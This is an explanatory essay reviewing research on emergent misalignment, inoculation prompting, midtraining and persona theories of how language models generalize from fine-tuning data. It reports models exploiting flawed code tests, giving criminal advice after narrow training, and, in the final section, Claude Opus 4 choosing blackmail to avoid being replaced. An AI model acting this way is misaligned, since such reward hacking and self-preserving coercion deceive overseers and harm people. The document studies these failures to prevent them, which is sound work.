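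Some datasets have this effect without obviously teaching a bad character. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These models became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats the odd answers as a sign of malign intent. Another possibility is that training on any strange answers moves a model away from its usual assistant character, and so from the good behaviour that goes with it.

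### Evidence for a bad character

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) provides evidence from a model's internals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

The team then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component became notably more active after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain.

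Adding activity along this component made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost eliminating it after training on insecure code but having less effect after training on bad legal information. The component therefore seems to help cause the misbehaviour, although adding enough of it to produce misalignment sometimes also made the answers incoherent.

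Evans suggests why a model might settle on such a character. Pretraining text describes many people who are bad in general, but hardly anyone who sabotages Python code and is otherwise kind and honest. If the generally bad character starts out 100 times as probable as the narrow saboteur, and both predict the training answers equally well, it stays 100 times as probable however many examples the model sees. (Midtraining can change the starting probabilities.) Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, because networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

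Another experiment by Evans's team shows how much a model can infer about a character. The team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, that together matched Hitler's biography. Each fact was harmless on its own, so a filter that checked them separately would have passed them all. The fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the team had kept out of the training data.

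### Evidence for closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that describing the effect as an evil persona makes it sound more general than it is. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activations on each everyday prompt were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, its answers tended to be less evil on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

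A further experiment compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. If fine-tuning produced the same general character as the instruction did, distance should matter equally in both. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
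| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

Results from three of the models support the argument, but in Olmo the two correlations are almost the same. Distance may also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. With the medical, financial and sports datasets, the closer prompts tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code.

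The form of the data matters too. Datasets written as code produced about half as much misalignment on average as datasets with the same content written as advice. Different datasets can also change a model's internals in different ways. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction in its activations most associated with its own misalignment cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised misaligned answers to 15.3%.

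These findings are evidence against the idea that a single evil persona takes over the whole model. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning makes a bad character more likely to appear, and more so the more closely a prompt resembles the training data. That would explain why the answers are villainous and why they appear more often on some prompts than on others.

### Why training doesn't stop at the narrow task

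In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model a narrow task without causing wider misbehaviour. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They then trained one model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. None gave a clearly better result. On tests of at least 200 questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run that fitted the data less well.

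The starting model partly determines which questions get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Its activations on a question before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The same starting model also shows different patterns of misbehaviour when trained on different datasets.

Some of the misalignment may come from forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which is hard to explain as the model learning a bad character.

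Singular learning theory suggests another reason why a model might learn more than the narrow task. The formula from the first section, *n* × loss + λ × log *n*, approximates a quantity called free energy, and solutions with lower free energy are more probable. A solution with a low λ lies in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the network's weights work about equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one:

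log(probability of simple / probability of complex) ≈ Δλ × log *n* − δ × *n*.

The simple solution is more probable as long as *n* / log *n* is less than Δλ / δ, where Δλ is the complex solution's extra complexity and δ is the simple solution's extra loss per example.

Suppose the generally bad character is the simple solution, the narrow saboteur is the complex one, and Δλ is 10. A developer adds ordinary conversations with good answers to the insecure code, and the bad character's loss on each conversation is 0.5 units higher than the saboteur's. The table gives the logarithm of the odds, which is positive when the bad character is more likely.

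| Share of ordinary conversations | δ | 1,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 64 | 57 | −1 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 44 | −63 | −401 |

If the data contains no ordinary conversations, adding more insecure code only makes the bad character more probable. If 1% of the examples are ordinary conversations, the saboteur fits the data better than the bad character, but it doesn't become more probable until there are about 19,800 examples. At 5%, about 3,200 examples are enough.

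These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a generally bad character has a lower λ. But ordinary training can follow the pattern the formula predicts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the data. They also warn that compressing a finished model to run on a phone tends to trade accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

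Real training also has more than two possible solutions. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained a harmful ingredient. The model behaved normally on most subjects, but when someone asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave suggestions such as stealing cargo from ships. The harmless recipes had ruled out a character who behaves badly on every subject, but the training data still fit one who behaves badly whenever the subject is related to the sea.

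### Behaviour learned under one persona

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's default persona, its usual assistant manner, influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that particular prompts add local personas. On this view, training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so its effects spread widely, while training under an unusual prompt mostly affects behaviour under that prompt.

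To test how far learned behaviours spread, researchers fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong solutions and exploiting flawed code tests. The researchers defined narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. For example, Llama-3.1-8B trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, so the narrowness was only 9.6 percentage points.

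Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Greater distance was associated with narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The strength of the correlation varied between behaviours, so they recommend using distance only to rank prompts.

The team also changed the distance to test whether it causes narrowness or is only correlated with it. They trained a model under a "Playful Mentor" prompt to reproduce its own default responses to ordinary web text, which reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001. They then taught it three of the behaviours under the same prompt.

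| Behaviour | Narrowness without the extra step | Narrowness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Confirming wrong solutions | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Exploiting flawed tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

The behaviours spread more widely, as the theory predicts, but extra training may have some effect of its own. In a control with a different prompt, the distance hardly changed, yet the narrowness of confirming wrong solutions still fell to 16.9, while the narrowness of exploiting tests rose to 26.0.

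OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The habit was most common in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A Nerdy response was therefore roughly 80 times as likely as other responses to mention goblins.

OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning creatures such as goblins to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The demonstrations for later training also included model-written answers that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The habit may therefore have spread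 between models partly through the reuse of answers as training data, and not through generalization alone.

### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting limits what a model learns from its training examples. The developer adds an instruction to the examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it still learned to use capitals but almost never answered new prompts in Spanish.

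Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The loss is about 4.6 (−log 0.01) without the instruction but only 0.05 with it, which leaves the model little to learn about answering in Spanish.

The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes or exploiting flawed tests, though the models still learned the narrow behaviours. An instruction saying that the code often had subtle errors also reduced broad misalignment, but one that only mentioned writing code did not.

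Tan and colleagues think the teaching control works for the same reason, because the request gives an innocent explanation for the flaws. But a model from the teaching control still gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original model gave none under the same instruction.

Evans reports that models seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests after innocent explanations, mixing in good data or corrective fine-tuning, but misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training context. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0%. Evans's results make such quick repairs harder to trust, so a developer who uses this one should also test the model on prompts that resemble the insecure code.

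### Preserving the default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, persona-preserving regularization, which penalizes changes to the model's answers under the default prompt while it learns a task under another prompt. When they used this penalty while teaching Llama to mention goblins, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

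They also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader had a flaw that let a model pass by writing its own empty test. For each method, the table gives the average accuracy across four system prompts and the range of rates at which the model exploited the flaw.

| Method | Average accuracy | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 0% |
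| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Usual penalty for changing the model | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Both penalties prevented the exploit. The new penalty also kept the improvement in accuracy, at least in this one small model, whereas the usual one prevented most of it.

The result is less clear evidence for the persona hierarchy. If the penalty only confined behaviour to its training context, the model should have kept exploiting the flaw under the training prompt, but it almost never did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning had little to reward. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, by contrast, teaches the behaviour directly.

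### Forecasting the outcome

A dataset that does not determine which value a model learns can still have a predictable effect, because different models share much of their inductive bias. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well this effect can be predicted before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Their more than 5,000 forecasting questions each ask whether a given dataset will make a given model noticeably worse in one of these ways.

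Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets it had not seen and on five models more capable than those it had learned from. They measured the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
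| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.79 |
| A simple statistical model, given the same signals | 0.80 |

Two of the signals are a language model's ratings of the dataset: how coherently it pushes towards the specific misbehaviour, and how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. The others are how often the specific misbehaviour increased in past experiments and how often the target model already shows it. The statistical model relies mostly on the two ratings, especially the one for misbehaviour of any kind. This fits the evidence that narrow flaws can have broad effects. A forecaster that looked only for examples of deception would miss deception caused by training on bad recipes.

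The forecasts are useful but uncertain. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting a 22% chance would give a mean squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the statistical model. The statistical model was also trained only on cases of fine-tuning on small sets of demonstrations, with misbehaviour measured by multiple-choice questions.

Chen and colleagues also used the signals to find and remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of fine-tuning conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining examples usually misbehaved less than models trained on the full set. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

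## The same demonstrations, two different values

The insecure-code experiments started from ordinary models, so pretraining and earlier safety training had already shaped their inductive bias. Developers can also change the starting point on purpose. If a set of demonstrations fits two values, midtraining on suitable documents might make one of them easier to learn. The developer could then choose between the values without adding demonstrations that distinguish them.

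### Reasons for liking cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a deliberately trivial dataset of chats in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for things associated with American culture, or just a taste in cheese.

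The team wrote two specifications of how a model should behave and why. One based the cheese preferences on affordability and the other on American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about the first specification and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. Then they fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

The two models generalized differently to subjects the chats never mentioned. The affordability model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the team trained other models on the same documents and general instruction data but no cheese chats. These models showed the new preferences less strongly, so the chats also contributed to the effect. The team trained four models for each condition.

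The control matters because documents that praise American culture could make a model more pro-American by themselves. To choose between candidate values, the documents have to change what the model learns from the chats. Baines and colleagues measured this by repeating the experiment on six models and calculating an interaction:

interaction = both − chats only − documents only + neither,

where each term is how strongly a model shows the value after that training. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers at a rate of 0.40 with neither, 0.42 with the chats, 0.55 with the documents and 0.70 with both. The interaction is 0.70 − 0.42 − 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.13, which is the extra effect of combining the two.

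| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve interactions are reliably above zero, though one only barely, and the other five are compatible with no effect. In Llama, the documents about America changed what the model learned from the chats, but the documents about affordability did not.

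An interaction can also be positive even when the chats lower the score. OLMo trained on the America documents was less pro-American after the cheese chats than without them. Its interaction is positive only because the chats lowered the score even more in the model trained on no documents.

Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and did not have all the original data and scoring code, so their results don't refute the original finding. They do suggest that the effect is small and varies between models.

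### Charter and Coin

Baines and colleagues also designed a larger experiment in an invented world, to limit the influence of what the model already knew. In this world, AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to crews. The dispatchers follow a rulebook, the Charter, in one set of documents and maximize profit, a motive the team calls Coin, in the other. The payment for each voyage is fixed, so the most profitable crew is the one with the lowest total quote.

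The Charter never mentions cost. To qualify, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, have completed fewer than three voyages that week, and hold any specialty the voyage requires. The qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and three further criteria break ties.

Here are the crews from one of the demonstrations, for a voyage of difficulty 4. Each total is the crew's fees for three sailors over five days.

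| Crew | Skill | Total quote in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so either motive leads to choosing Kest. The assistant's answer in the demonstration names Kest without giving a reason.

Changing the prices is enough to make an example that distinguishes Coin from the Charter. If Kest charged a starting fee of 400 coins instead of 40, its total would be 765. A dispatcher who follows Coin would then choose Uvara, while one who follows the Charter would still choose Kest. In the main tests, the Charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

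The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. In midtraining, it trained on 190 million tokens of one set of documents, counting repeats, mixed with the same amount of ordinary text. It then went through general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 demonstrations. A control model trained only on ordinary text in midtraining. The table shows what the models chose when the two motives conflicted. The remaining choices were other crews or unreadable answers.

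| Documents | Demonstrations | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Coin | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| None | 164 favor Coin | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 164 favor Coin | 13% | 82% |
| None | 164 favor Charter | 77% | 9% |
| Coin | 164 favor Charter | 38% | 46% |

When all the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. Before any demonstrations, the model with Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 33% of the time, and the control did so 16% of the time. The interaction formula therefore gives 90 − 37 − 33 + 16 = 36 percentage points for the Charter, and it gives 14 for Coin. These figures are rough because 57% of the control's answers before the demonstrations were unreadable. Still, the documents seem to have changed what this model learned from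 the demonstrations more than they did in most of the cheese experiments.

### When 2% of the demonstrations disagree

When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with examples that contradicted the midtrained motive, Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control (lower rows of the table). Using about five times as many tokens of Charter documents raised the rate only to 17%.

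The Coin documents kept more of their effect in this model. Coin choices fell from 92% to 46%, still more than the 38% that followed the Charter. The paper's figures therefore contradict its text, which describes the preference as reversing in both directions. The control, given the same 164 examples, chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time.

This resistance may not be typical, since Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters reversed in both directions. For example, after the largest dose of Coin documents, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the cheapest crew 84% of the time with ambiguous demonstrations, but 17% of the time when 164 of them favored the Charter. Most conditions had a single training run, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

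The contrary examples also made the Charter models more sensitive to price. With ambiguous demonstrations, they chose the Charter's crew about equally often whatever it cost. With 164 examples favoring Coin, they chose that crew much less often as its price rose. They seem to have begun trading off the rules against price, a tradeoff that isn't part of either motive as the team defined it.

### Why so few examples were enough

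The 164 short examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because the ambiguous demonstrations fitted both motives and did not favor either one. Once the 164 examples favored Coin, it fitted all 8,192 demonstrations, while the Charter fitted only 98% of them, and the model mostly learned the motive that fitted better. A developer would want this result if the 164 examples are correct, but it is a serious problem if they are mistakes.

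The contrary examples also account for a large part of the training loss. After ambiguous demonstrations alone, the Charter model chose the cheapest crew in 7% of conflicts. If we treat this as the probability it gives to the Coin answer, its loss on a contrary example is −log 0.07, or about 2.7. If it gives the right answer to an ambiguous example a probability of 98%, its loss there is about 0.02. The total loss would then be about 436 for the 164 contrary examples and 162 for the other 8,028, so 2% of the examples would produce almost three quarters of the loss.

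Another explanation treats the demonstrations as evidence about a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them as the assistant. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes this view, fine-tuning shifts the model towards the character that best explains the training examples.

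A strong prior can decide between two values when the demonstrations fit both equally well, but a little direct evidence can overcome it. Suppose the documents make a Charter-following assistant a million times as probable as a profit-seeking one. As in Evans's argument about the bad character and the narrow saboteur, demonstrations that fit both equally well leave these odds unchanged. Now suppose the profit-seeker would give the answer in a contrary example 95% of the time, and the Charter-follower 1% of the time. Each contrary example then multiplies the odds in favor of the profit-seeker by 95. After four examples, the profit-seeker is about 81 times as probable as the Charter-follower.

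Training is less decisive in practice than this calculation suggests. After 164 contrary examples, the calculated odds would overwhelmingly favor the motive those examples support, but the model with Coin documents still chose the cheapest crew almost half the time. Training can also stop before such a small share of examples has much effect, as happened with some of the game agents.

Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture that no single motive fits, in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favored the Charter and 10% favored Coin. The mixture removed most of the documents' effect in both directions. A developer therefore can't expect documents to settle a conflict within the demonstrations.

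### Comparing the two experiments

Both papers found that documents can determine which value a model learns when the demonstrations fit more than one. The cheese chats contradicted neither specification, so the experiment could not show how easily contrary data would undo the effect.

The two experiments also test different kinds of generalization. The cheese models had to apply a value learned from food to fashion or politics. The dispatcher kept doing the same task, and only the relation between the Charter and the prices changed. The 90% and 92% therefore come from an easier test, and are weak evidence of whether a Charter-trained model would favor rules over profit in another job.

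The models in the two experiments also differed in what they already knew. Llama's pretraining data presumably covered affordability and patriotism many times, so the documents only had to connect them to cheese. The Charter was new to the dispatcher models, so their documents had to teach its rules as well as the motive. This may be why midtraining had no effect on choices in the smallest dispatcher model, which had 4 billion parameters, although an 8-billion-parameter model was large enough for the cheese experiment.

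Li and colleagues had reported elsewhere that midtraining made models more resistant to contrary examples. Baines and colleagues repeated that test on agents in ethical dilemmas. With 2% contrary examples, one model misbehaved 65% of the time without the midtraining documents and 31% of the time with them. With the documents and no contrary examples, the rate was 6%. The documents helped considerably, so the near-total loss of the Charter preference seems less likely to be a general rule.

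The type of error in real data would also matter. All 164 contrary examples supported the same alternative motive. If a careless annotator had picked crews at random, the mistakes would not have favored Coin so consistently. A systematic bias, such as a habit of approving the cheapest option, would be more dangerous than random errors, even if it affected few examples.

### Rules without demonstrations

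The demonstrations so far covered the right kind of situation but did not distinguish between two motives. Baines and colleagues also studied the other coverage problem, where some situations never appear in the demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on examples that all favored the Charter over Coin. Seven of the Charter's rules can decide between crews, but two never did in these examples: the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break favoring crews that had deferred more voyages that quarter.

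The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without Charter documents. On the other two, the documents helped only partly.

| Model | Followed the two missing rules without Charter documents | With Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Even this partial success depended on the kind of document. About half the documents worked through specific cases, while the others only described how dispatchers follow the Charter. When the team replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with an equal amount of description, the benefit of midtraining shrank by a reported factor of 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma.

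Another experiment removed the worked cases for every rule and used ambiguous demonstrations again. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model chose the Charter's crew 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with descriptions alone and 22% with no documents. Removing the cases from the Coin documents made little difference (81% with them, 79% without), perhaps because "choose the lowest total quote" needs less illustration than a list of seven rules. The control model also already favored the cheapest crew.

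The worked cases make it harder to separate midtraining from demonstrations. The team didn't control the prices in them, and notes that the two motives probably agreed in some cases and conflicted in others. Some of the documents may therefore have been examples that distinguish the two motives, written as memos and incident reports. If so, the model learned part of the motive from examples rather than explanations, and midtraining would be less useful for behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

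The team found a similar problem with an invented programming language, "Python 4". The documents described eight coding rules that the team measured, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. In the GLM-4.5-Air model trained on the most documents, use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% during fine-tuning, but use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The examples never broke those other rules, so contradictory examples don't explain the fall. The model may have learned to write code like the examples and gradually forgotten the other rules.

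### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect even without contrary examples. Baines and colleagues studied this in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They took the change that midtraining made to the base model's weights and added it to the weights of the public assistant version.

The paper reports that after fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34% over the control. Its full results table shows a smaller gap of 20 points (40% against 20%). After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and every model chose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases.

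Both motives earn the same reward in ambiguous situations. Before reinforcement learning, the model with Charter documents already chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew, 32% against 26%. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the tendency that was already more common.

When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, the documents gave it a moderate preference for the Charter, and reinforcement learning slightly reduced that preference. The model often used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes repeating exact phrases from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It had retained at least part of the Charter, but the team could not tell whether it had forgotten the other rules or was ignoring them.

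OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a similar weakening in a model comparable to o4-mini, a reasoning model. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, a second trained on the same amount of text about systems that behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

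On questions that resembled the documents, the version trained on good behaviour did best and the one trained on bad behaviour did worst. On more realistic conversations and tasks, neither of those two versions did consistently better than the other. In one test, the documents about bad behaviour led to better results. OpenAI suggests that making the topic more salient may have helped, whichever kind of behaviour the documents described. The documents presented fictional scenarios rather than explanations of the model's own rules, so the experiment doesn't directly test the method used with the cheese chats.

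### Adding an association and overriding one

The cheese and shipping experiments are favorable cases in that models had little reason to connect cream cheese with patriotism, or an imaginary rulebook with anything, before the documents made the connection. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether documents can also override a connection a model already has.

They chose to study the link between exploiting flawed tests and wider misbehaviour, which inoculation prompting can weaken. Their 56,000 documents presented exploiting flawed tests as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, and it then learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding problems whose tests were wrong.

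The documents failed to prevent broad misalignment. On a combined score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, models with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and models without them 0.25 to 0.36. In models without the documents, an instruction during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable did prevent broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour, and that this outweighed any protective effect. The documents alone had caused some misbehaviour on one test before reinforcement learning.

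The same method succeeded in adding a new connection. Another set of documents described models that cheat on tests as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. A model given these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents had no meaningful effect on its reasons. The results support the idea that documents add connections more easily than they override existing ones, but come from one model and one training environment. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification, because presenting cheating as helpful also adds a connection.

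One way to avoid existing connections is to invent a word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only in a context marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, written in a style such as German or Shakespearean prose, with the token in the system prompt.

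In tests without the token, a 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved more broadly 17% of the time. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model with the same system prompts but no such documents. The harmless writing styles still carried over, so the documents influenced which parts of the demonstrations generalized.

However, the result was fragile. It did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought back some misbehaviour even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting was about as effective against broad misbehaviour and more effective against risky advice, and it needs no midtraining.

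### Stated and enacted motives

Asking a model about its values might be a quick way to check which one it has learned. Baines and colleagues compared two models that had both trained on Charter documents, one with ambiguous demonstrations and the other with 164 examples favoring Coin. They asked both models about the Charter's rules, how they would choose a crew, and what they would do in other settings, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier or to one that was owed it under a fairness policy.

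The two models knew the Charter equally well and endorsed following rules over profit at similar rates, but one chose the Charter's crew in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. A developer could not have seen this difference in the conversations, but could have found it by testing the models on a few assignments in which the Charter's crew cost more.

Jose and Stastny found a similar gap. After training on the documents, their model described cheating on tests favorably, even under adversarial questioning, and judged its own cheating more favorably than the original model did. Judging by its answers, the model had accepted that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, but when it learned to cheat, it generalized as if cheating went with bad behaviour.

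These gaps can exist even if the models aren't hiding anything. Questions about the Charter resemble the documents, while assignments resemble the demonstrations. The 164 contrary examples taught the model only to name a crew, so fine-tuning could change its choice of crew without changing what it had learned to write about the Charter.

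## Teaching reasons as well as examples in ethical dilemmas

Whether a model came to prefer cheap cheese or an imaginary rulebook mattered little. Developers of real assistants want to teach values such as honesty and respect for human oversight, but they can't demonstrate these in every situation an assistant will face. Researchers at Anthropic have studied how to teach such values for situations the demonstrations don't cover, using fictional dilemmas in which a model can protect itself or its goal by harming someone.

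### The agentic misalignment test

In the best-known dilemma, a model works as a company's email agent. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the employee in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair, or keep answering emails and accept being replaced. Other versions let it leak company data or put an employee in danger. Researchers call such harmful behaviour agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its work on the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

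The scenario is deliberately dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that its purpose was to give policymakers visceral results. It also tests generalization, because it looked nothing like Claude's safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools such as email.

In the longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to this gap in coverage. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about fictional AI systems, many of which behave badly. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

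### Near-copies of the test, and advice to people

Kutasov and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on its own answers to thousands of scenarios they had generated, which were much like the test. They kept only the answers in which the model resisted the temptation. In a second version, they instructed the model to take norms and honesty seriously while it wrote its answers, then removed the instruction before training. The model also resisted the temptation in these answers, but it discussed the ethics of the choice at more length.

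A third dataset used a different situation, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, for example on whether a power company should let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. The table gives the average rate of misaligned choices in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

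| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, plain answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, answers that discuss ethics | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

It makes sense that the plain answers had a small effect, because the model wrote them itself and already resisted the temptation most of the time. If it did so in 78% of cases, as on the test, the loss on that decision was only −log 0.78, or about 0.25, which left little to learn. The answers that discussed ethics differed more from what the model would otherwise have written, so besides giving it reasons, they also pushed it harder away from its old behaviour.

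In one variation, Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before the well-behaved answers during training, and misalignment fell further, which fits this explanation. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the instruction makes the trained behaviour more surprising.

### The test and the held-out audit

A low score on the test could mean that the model had learned to recognize this kind of scenario, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for misbehaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on near-copies did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure, although it had seen far less data.

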